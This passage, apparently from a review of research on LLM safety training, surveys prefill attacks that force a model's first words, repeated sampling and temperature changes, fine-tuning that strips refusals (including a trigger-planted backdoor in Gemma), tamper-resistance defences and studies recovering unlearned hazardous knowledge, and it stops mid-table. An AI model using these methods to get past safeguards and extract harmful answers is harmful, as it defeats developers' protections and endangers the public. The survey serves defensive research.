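Among the six large recent models with the fullest results, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. A kind of opening counted as successful on a request if any of its five versions worked. An adversary who tried all 23 kinds got a harmful answer to nearly every request. For DeepSeek-R1 the forced opening was hardly needed, since 115 ordinary samples already produced a harmful answer to 83%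 of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without a forced opening. Kimi's result is a clear case of the relative claim, because its harmful answers were rare under ordinary sampling but the same number of attempts with forced openings produced one for almost every request.

Qwen3-Next Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was a partial exception. The best generic opening worked on about 32% of requests, and the generic openings together worked on 75%. An opening written for this model worked on 54.8%, and on 83.8% when the researchers also cut the model's reasoning short. They say they did little to optimise their tailored openings.

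Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they were more vulnerable, so greater ability evidently doesn't bring deeper suppression. Newer training may have helped a little, though. The plainest opening, a stock phrase of agreement, succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average across the six models, while the most successful kind averaged 73.7%.

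In reasoning models (the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking), successful attacks usually produced the harmful content in the reasoning, and the model often refused when it moved on to its final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these attacks as successes because the harmful content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The refusal returned when the model began a new part of its output, as it did when Zhang and colleagues repeated the marker.

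The researchers didn't check whether the answers were factually correct, and their requests called for knowledge more than reasoning. They did measure how forced openings affect general ability. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but its score fell by between 10 and 54 percentage points with generic openings that made it skip its reasoning. A tailored opening lowered its score by only 4.8 points. The Qwen3-Next models lost little with most kinds of opening. A forced opening can therefore make a model more likely to comply but less capable, and measuring compliance alone would not reveal the loss of ability.

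### Defences that go deeper into the answer

Several groups have since tried to extend suppression along the whole answer. PEARL, the recovery training described in the previous section, is one such method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the depth of its own training by following the tokens of an unsafe answer one at a time. The suppression at position t is

δ(t) = log p_before(token t) − log p_after(token t),

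where both probabilities are conditional on the request and on the unsafe answer so far. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 for the comparison training and 9.0 for the new method. In natural logarithms, the first figure means that each unsafe token became about 27 times less likely, and the second about 8,000 times. Even the comparison training, then, did something to the later tokens. These figures describe particular wordings, however. A model can avoid one set of sentences and still give the same instructions in others, so the fact that the new method also resisted forced openings better is stronger evidence than the measurement itself.

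The same caution applies to *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety. It reports that KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to dangerous requests and low on ordinary requests. The high divergence shows that the answers have changed, but harmful ones may still be possible to elicit.

Attack results are mixed. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the average success rate of forced openings of 5 to 25 tokens fell from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. The final rate was at most 5.5% in three models, so it must have averaged at least 46% in the other two. The paper suggests that some models may also need training on forced openings. All these tests used standard openings. Struppek and colleagues' experience with Qwen3-Next Thinking suggests that an adversary who studies one model will do better than they imply.

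Other defences act while the model is running. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) records how strongly a request activates the model's internal signals of harmfulness and refusal, and restores the refusal signal if a forced opening weakens it. This substantially reduced the success of both short and long openings without retraining. A company can build this defence into its service, as it can Zhang and colleagues' repeated marker, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

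Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, argue that if the first words decide everything, a developer should put the safety decision there explicitly. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then commits to complying or refusing, and only then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards it for making the right decision at the end of a long conversation. Across five tests in which users approach a harmful request gradually, Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in one version and 92.9% in another. The method also increased refusals of harmless requests, which roughly doubled on one test, from 10.0% to about 21%.

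The difference between trained and untrained versions was largest around the decision and faded after it, so the training still counts as shallow by Qi and colleagues' measure. This is not a serious weakness when a user can only chat with the model. But Ma and colleagues also found that overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so someone who can write the opening of the model's reply has an obvious place to interfere.

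### Who can still write the opening

For hosted models, much depends on whether the company lets users prefill answers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to control the format of an answer or keep Claude in character, and Qi and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers could use the same feature. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling, described in the opening section, also applies to customers who use Claude 4.6 and later models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's reference pages still describe the feature and list an error for models that don't support it.

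Anthropic's change applies only to its own models. Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported prefilling. No provider can stop people from prefilling a model they have already downloaded.

### Changing the settings, or just asking again

An adversary can also get past a refusal by chance. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that varying the sampling settings, such as the temperature, was often enough to bring harmful answers out of safety-trained open models. Shallow alignment explains why. Suppose a refusal opening has a probability of 99.9% and a compliant one 0.1%, which gives odds of 999 to 1. Doubling the temperature from its normal value of 1 reduces these odds to their square root, about 32 to 1, so the compliant opening comes up about 3% of the time. If nothing later in the answer holds the model back, the adversary needs only that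 opening. Under this kind of attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 54.9% of Qi and colleagues' requests and 84.3% of the set Huang and colleagues used. The recovery examples cut the second figure to 1.0%, which is good evidence that the later tokens were the weak point.

Repeated sampling is even simpler because the adversary just asks again without changing anything. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models 10,000 times each, at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

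| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, a judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would make about 63% of requests seem to produce a harmful answer even if none did. But even if every Olmo-3-7B answer marked harmful was a mistake by the judge, and these mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be only about two in 100,000. Mistakes at that rate would affect no more than 18% of another model's requests. Most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore probably real, unless the judge is worse at assessing Llama's answers than Olmo's.

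If an attacker can only repeat one request, training that makes the answer a hundred times rarer means the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts on average. The relative claim is therefore false for this attacker, and the absolute claim would hold only if training made the answer more common. With other methods, such as forced openings and well-chosen wordings, the effort needed is not tied to the answer's rarity in this way.

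Generating 10,000 short answers with a small open model takes little compute, though a person or program still has to pick out the harmful one. Sending the same request 10,000 times to a hosted service would be expensive and easy to notice.

### Forecasting the rare cases

A developer can't try every request that users will send, but can estimate how likely the worst of them is to elicit a bad output. Jones and colleagues, whose accuracy figures appeared in the opening section, do this by extrapolating from the extreme tail. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n queries. They found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so plotting log(−log Q(n)) against log n gives a roughly straight line, which they extend to larger n.

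Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries produces the harmful output with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 queries, 3.4 for 100,000 and 2.5 for a million. The most dangerous of a million queries would then produce the harmful output about once in 340 attempts, compared with once in a million attempts for the most dangerous of the 1,000 tested.

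The method looks only at the tail because the worst query is hard to predict from the average one. A rival method fitted a bell curve to all the queries (after taking logarithms) and underestimated the most dangerous query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for the key ingredient. Forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more often than not were right 75% of the time.

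Angell and colleagues applied a similar idea to their estimates for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They could reliably predict from 30% of the rewordings how likely the rest were to contain a query above a given level of danger. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new versions of requests already represented in the 30%.

A straight line in the tail also can't reveal a kind of query that the test set doesn't contain. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) works out how often this will happen. Suppose a fraction ε of queries belong to a separate, more dangerous group. The chance that a test of m queries contains none of them while a deployment of N queries contains at least one is about

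e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε)).

If one query in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer who tests 1,000 queries and then serves 100,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous queries in testing and at least one in deployment. A forced opening is an extreme case because it never occurs in ordinary traffic. Testing on more of that traffic won't help forecast its effect, but an adversary can use it every time.

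### Is a forced opening easier than the base model?

Forced openings show that many trained models can still be made to give harmful answers. The absolute claim also requires the trained model to be easier to push into them than its base model was, and the base models already gave harmful answers often. Llama-2-7B gave them to 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' requests with no forced opening, while its safety-trained version reached only 57.0% with forty forced tokens. The forced opening therefore restored most of the base model's rate but did not exceed it. Struppek and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3's base models often gave harmful answers under ordinary repeated sampling.

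A fairer test would force the same opening on both models. Xue and colleagues came close to this with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna, which had safety training, and Wizard-Vicuna, which did not. With forced openings of various lengths, the safety training gave no protection, but Xue and colleagues report no sign that it made the attack easier. This is what we would expect if suppression made bad outputs rarer without changing how hard they are to elicit on purpose. But this is only one pair, and neither is a base model. Vicuna's training may also have been unusually weak, since the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on Vicuna but only 27.1% and 17.7% of the time on the two Llama 2 models in the same study.

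Shallow alignment itself poses a problem for the absolute claim. If a trained model's predictions after a harmful opening are nearly the same as the base model's, then a given opening must work about equally well on both. It could work better on the trained model only if training made harmful later tokens more likely. Training a model to answer questions could do that, by teaching it to finish writing a set of instructions that a base model might abandon halfway. This is one more reason to include a helpful-only model in the comparison.

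## Is the behaviour still in the weights? Evidence from fine-tuning

A fine-tuning attack changes a model's weights, unlike forcing the first words of an answer. The amount of training the attack takes can help show what the weights held beforehand. If an hour of training brings back an ability that takes weeks to teach from scratch, most of that ability must still have been in the weights, and safety training had only suppressed it.

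Many studies measure how quickly fine-tuning brings a behaviour back, but not how long a model that never had the behaviour would take to learn it. This is a serious gap when the behaviour is a disposition, because a model can pick up a new disposition from a few examples. Fast learning is good evidence that the model already had the abilities the behaviour draws on, but poor evidence that it already had the disposition.

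The proper control is a model of the same design that never had the behaviour, trained on the same examples for the same number of steps. Lee, Foote and colleagues used this control in their Korean experiment, and O'Brien and colleagues used something close to it, their filtered models, but both studies tested knowledge or skills. Studies of refusal generally lack such a control, and it is hard to say what would serve as one. A base model is unsuitable because base models already answer many harmful requests.

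A partial substitute is to check whether the fine-tuning examples contain the facts that the restored answers need. If they contain none of those facts, the model must have drawn them from its weights.

### Six steps of training

Qi and colleagues measured how quickly fine-tuning can undo safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Each gradient step adjusts the weights slightly to make a batch of examples more probable. The share of harmful answers in tests rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

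After a few steps of fine-tuning, the model's predictions had changed most in the first few tokens of the answer. The safety-trained model had given these tokens of the harmful answers much lower probabilities than the tokens that followed, so they produced the largest gradients. This fits shallow alignment, in which later tokens need little correction because safety training hardly changed the model's predictions for them.

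To test whether the openings really mattered, Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that resists change in the first five tokens. The rule multiplies the push on each token by

w = 2/(1 + r^β),

where r is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its original probability, and β sets the strength of the protection. At first r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the push falls to 2% of normal for the second to fifth tokens (β = 2), but only to 89% for later ones (β = 0.1).

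The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on different kinds of data. The untouched models scored below 2%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary training | Llama 2, openings protected | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, openings protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
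| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Protecting five tokens blocked most of the damage, which is much stronger evidence than the size of the gradients. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this protection, but someone with a downloaded model can leave it out.

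The second row is better evidence about suppression than the first. Its examples trained the models to describe themselves as obedient and to begin their answers by agreeing. This made the models more willing to answer, but any knowledge they had about the subjects of the test requests was there before the fine-tuning. However, experts didn't check whether the harmful answers would work.

Another of these experiments was designed to create a large gap between ordinary and deliberate use. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 100 refusals mixed with 100 harmful answers to requests that contained a secret trigger. Gemma then answered harmfully 2.0% of the time without the trigger and 82.3% of the time with it. This shows that harmful answers can be rare in ordinary use and still very easy to elicit on purpose. However, ordinary safety training plants no such trigger, so the result isn't evidence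 about its usual effects.

### Losing safety by accident

The last three rows of the table come from training that nobody meant to be harmful. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers about fifteenfold, and fine-tuning it to write database queries raised the rate tenfold. This is evidence that safety training had not removed the ability to give harmful answers, because dialogue summaries don't teach a model how to commit fraud or write malware. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the equivalent test on models that had never learned the dangerous biology, training on unrelated text did not give them that knowledge.

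Fine-tuning may still have created some of the new compliance. A model trained only to carry out whatever task the input contains could learn to do so without checking whether the task is harmful. In that case, the harmless data taught the model some of its tendency to comply, and only the knowledge was there before.

The effect also varies a lot. Gemma barely changed in any of the three cases, and training on mathematics hardly affected either model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models and found that harmless fine-tuning generally made them more harmful, with little loss of ability. Deeper safety training seems to help somewhat. The version of Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, although harmful data could still make it unsafe.

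### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is easy to undo because models are elastic. By this they mean that a model disturbed by further training tends to return to the distribution it learned from its largest body of training data, the pretraining text.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that gives a text a high probability can store it in few bits, so learning to predict a dataset amounts to learning to compress it. Suppose a model learns from a very large dataset (pretraining) and a small one (safety training), and then from a third, smaller still, that is unrelated to either. Compression of both earlier datasets gets worse. According to the theorem, up to a constant factor,

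loss on the safety data = k × loss on the pretraining data,

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. With two trillion tokens of pretraining text and 200 million of safety data, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes a particular distribution of probability over possible texts, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. It also treats the datasets as one mixture, so it ignores the order of training. In practice safety training comes near the end, and it might be fragile because it is recent as well as small. The theorem shows that the fit to both datasets gets worse, with safety suffering more. It does not show that the model returns to its old behaviour, and Ji and colleagues offer two kinds of experiment as evidence for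 that claim.

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned a base model and saved it at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. But on safety data the gap was under 3% in five of the six comparisons for Llama 2. The loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the lower loss could mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

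In the second experiment, which bears directly on the absolute claim, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (from two to three trillion tokens), as the theory predicts.

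The results suggest that more safety training made these models easier to corrupt, but familiarity with the format could also explain them. The safe and unsafe answers came from the same collection, so longer safe training may have taught the models the question-and-answer format, which could have helped them learn from the unsafe examples faster. A control with the same amount of neutral training in that format would separate the two explanations. The experiment also varied the amount of safe training but included no model without any, so it can't show whether safety training makes a model easier to corrupt than no safety training.

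### Base models and chat models under the same attacks

Hossain and colleagues attacked both base models and their post-trained versions, which had received further training such as instruction and safety training. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, using nine kinds of tampering that changed a model's weights or internal activations. For each model, they searched for the most effective version of each attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, the search could produce a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with every request but scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%.

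Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it, and the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave scores of about 0.9, so their larger size did not protect them.

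After the attacks, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, harmfulness averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks with post-training and 0.84 without it. The post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often, and their harmful answers were of lower quality. Post-trained Llama 3 models were instead more harmful than their base versions, clearly so at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. They refused about as often as the base models but gave better answers.

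The better answers in the Llama result probably come from training in how to answer, so the result may not support the absolute claim, even though it appears to. The Qwen3 result contradicts the claim. These scores also measure how harmful a model becomes after a strong attack and indicate little about how many steps the attack took, so models could differ in the number of steps needed without the scores showing it.

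### What OpenAI found in gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before its release in August 2025. They had the data and computing power of a large developer, which outside researchers rarely have. They imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

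Wallace and colleagues used one stage of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and its general ability stayed intact. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and on hacking challenges. The results for the two subjects were very different.

The original model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it always refused. After the training, it scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing and from its better use of the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, and training on 264 challenges produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On simulated networks, every version failed every task unless the researchers supplied hints.

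Training recovered a great deal of ability that refusal had been hiding, but comparable effort added little when nothing was hidden. This contrast is only a partial control, because the subjects differ and Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Still, we would expect this pattern if fine-tuning attacks mostly uncover existing abilities and seldom create new ones.

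OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test whether this reduction mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without the reduction. The two models did about equally well on biology. Halving the data on a subject is evidently very different from leaving the subject out, which is what O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

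After the training, gpt-oss still scored below OpenAI's o3 on most tests, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it didn't reach the level the company calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This is reassuring only because the model's capabilities were limited. The training removed its refusals completely, so the result gives no reason to think a more capable model with equally removable refusals would be safe. Wallace and colleagues also note that they may not have reached the worst case, since their training dataset was small and they didn't try putting the filtered documents back.

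Few developers seem to run such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published shortly before the gpt-oss study, found no sign in public disclosures that makers of open-weight models comprehensively check what their models can do with the safeguards removed. People do remove them, and Sokhansanj, in a survey cited by Messenger, counted 8,608 collections of safety-modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, against 19% for the originals.

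### Training a model to resist training

If fine-tuning removes ordinary safety training so easily, a developer could train against the attack itself. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called TAR, which starts with a model that already has some safeguard. Each round of TAR copies the model, runs a short simulated fine-tuning attack on the copy, and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well, while a second term in the objective preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

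When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions worse, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the attacked copy's predictions about hazardous text worked better, holding back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. RMU is a standard unlearning method.

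| Model | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, average after 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The defence of knowledge looks impressive here, but it lowered the general knowledge score by more than 12 points. The same method did much less to protect refusal, reducing the average success rate of attacks only from 72.5% to 63.9%. An average also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an adversary who tries 26 attacks will keep the most successful one.

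Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal activations on harmful material into noise. Both defences failed after small changes to the original tests. In some cases, rerunning the same attack a few times with ordinary random variation was enough. TAR was first claimed to resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the revised paper gives a figure in the hundreds. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that, across the field, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find several hundred at best.

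Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers of safeguards limit their claims the way security ratings for safes do. One such rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would state how much effort it takes to elicit the behaviour, and for what kind of adversary. Some defences would earn a modest rating. When Hossain and colleagues weakened their attack to a short run on mostly harmless data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the same kind of defence made little difference.

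A model can also appear to resist because it has stopped working. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested 11 models every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The TAR model's error rate on hazardous biology averaged about 92%, which looks very safe but is higher than the 75% that guessing would give. Its average score on general questions was 14%, so it had apparently stopped giving usable answers to anything. It came last on a measure that multiplies safety by general ability. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321 on that measure, hardly different from the 0.316 of an undefended Llama.

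None of this shows that durable safeguards are impossible, but cost estimates suggest they are still a long way off. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models costs about $200. Those models are small, and the post notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed grows with model size.

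### Adversaries who can only send text

Fine-tuning results may not apply to someone who can only type into a chat window, because a fine-tuning attack can move the weights to settings whose effects no prompt could reproduce. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost its safety after six steps of fine-tuning, but before that it answered almost none of the same requests when Qi and colleagues asked directly. How easily fine-tuning removed its safety doesn't show how long a person would need to find a prompt that works.

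Resistance to fine-tuning is also a poor guide to resistance to other methods. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that models with safeguards against fine-tuning still held harmful knowledge that an adversary could access without training them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, whose tests include the newer Qwen3.5-9B, likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

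A failed fine-tuning attack can be better evidence about prompts than a successful one. If strong and varied training can't bring out a piece of knowledge, a prompt that doesn't supply it probably can't either. This inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but unsafe for one like TAR's, which was trained to obstruct fine-tuning and may still have the knowledge intact.

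## Does unlearning erase knowledge? Evidence from recovery studies

Unlearning is the most direct attempt to delete knowledge from a model that already has it. Ideally, the model would then behave like one trained from the start without the unwanted text, and keep its other knowledge. Developers can seldom afford to train that second model for comparison, so they usually judge unlearning by a test score. The standard test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity on which random guessing scores 25%. Several methods lower a model's score to about that level, but in recovery studies, researchers usually succeed in getting the knowledge back.

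### How unlearning works

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make text more probable. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the opposite for text that the model should forget. Nothing limits how improbable that text can become, so gradient ascent by itself can soon ruin the whole model. Developers often combine it with ordinary training on text that the model should keep, which is called gradient difference.

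Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does its damage more slowly. It minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where r is the probability of the unwanted text under the current model divided by its probability under the original, and β sets how fast the pressure fades. At the start r is 1, and the push against the text is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the push has fallen to 40% of that by the time the text is a million times less likely.

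RMU, which the previous section compared with TAR, changes the model's activations directly. The developer picks a random direction u and trains the model to make ‖h − c·u‖² small on unwanted text, where h is the activation pattern at a chosen layer and c is a fixed number. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the subject. A second loss term trains the model to keep its activations on harmless text unchanged.

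*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by their designers' intent. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, while RMU is meant only to stop the model from using it. But the survey reviews findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge work like suppression in practice.

One reason may be that gradient ascent can make every word of a text improbable without breaking the links between the words. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had a model memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then unlearned the lists until the model stopped producing that pair. When they retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although "Mark" was not in the new training text. If the lists had repeated the pair seven times, it came back in every trial after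 17 steps of retraining. With three repetitions it came back in 23% of trials, and with one it never did.

Reading a model's activations can also miss knowledge that unlearning has left in place. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to read the answers to WMDP's biology questions from the activations of a model treated with RMU. The best layer gave 31.8% accuracy, not far above guessing. But when they erased one direction from the activations at each layer, the same model scored 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

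### Testing on facts that the adversary never saw

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from an exact definition of removal. Let θ be the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the mutual information between U(θ) and Y is zero, which means that inspecting the unlearned weights would not help anyone predict the answer. If the true date had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way.

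Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that don't help in guessing one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and give four fifths to an adversary, who retrains the model on those 628 facts and tests it on the remaining 157. If unlearning only trained the model not to output facts of this kind, the retraining should reverse that for all of them. If the facts are independent, the retraining can't have taught the model the other 157, so any that return must still have been in the weights.

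Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on false answers. The facts to be unlearned were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from academic subjects, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Unlearning used plain sentences, but the retraining and the tests used multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models always regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

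Comparing with a retrained original is fair because practice with the question format could help both models. But the ratio slightly overstates recovery because both scores include lucky guesses. If the original scored 70%, a recovery of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 61.6%. After subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores, the unlearned model has still regained 81% of the original's knowledge. Retraining also brought back most of the forgotten dates when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%.

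A high score in this test shows that the knowledge was hidden, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill like programming, where practising some exercises helps with others.

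### Why late facts look easier to erase

Deeb and Roger also invented names with random birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning, they retrained the model on four fifths of the birth years. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on false answers were below 35%. A model that had never learned any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate of 35% is hardly better than that score, so these two ordinary methods may have come close to really removing the birth years.

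Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found with their "wrappers". A date in a history book also appears in many other texts, worded differently, so pretraining probably ties it to much more of what the model knows. The experiment with names is consistent with this, since pairs the model had seen more often were easier to recover.

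The low rates could also mean that the test misses hidden facts the model learned late, but another experiment by Deeb and Roger shows that it can find such facts. They designed the experiment to see whether retraining still works on a model that hides only some people's birthdays. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

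This is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, which teaches a model about invented authors and then asks it to forget them. Unlearning methods may look more durable on these benchmarks than they would on hazardous knowledge from pretraining, although Deeb and Roger tested only one set of facts learned late in training. Their explanation would also help account for the fragility of safety training, which also comes late.

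### Relearning from harmless text

An adversary without any of the deleted material may still be able to reverse unlearning. Hu and colleagues took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from the articles. None of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. They then retrained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that had undergone gradient ascent on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, on this text. A language model rated Zephyr's answers to 70 questions, asked without multiple-choice options, from 1 to 10. The average rating was about 5.9 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after retraining.

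The judge rated the quality and relevance of the answers, but no expert checked whether they were correct. Unlearning had caused the model to write broken text, so part of the rise may come from restored fluency. An experiment with a single checkable answer avoids this problem. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related text, applied unlearning, and then retrained it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. After light unlearning, the retrained model supplied her name more than 70% of the time. Deeper unlearning made the name harder to recover.

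It is less clear how closely the retraining text must resemble the deleted text. In the experiment with names, retraining on English text ending in "Anthony" restored the missing pair in every trial, compared with 20% of trials for lists of women's names and 9% for gibberish. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recovery to similar syntax. If so, harmless text on another subject could also restore deleted material.

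Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples to recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary refusal training, done with DPO, on the same hazardous subjects. The table gives scores on the biology questions, on which the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
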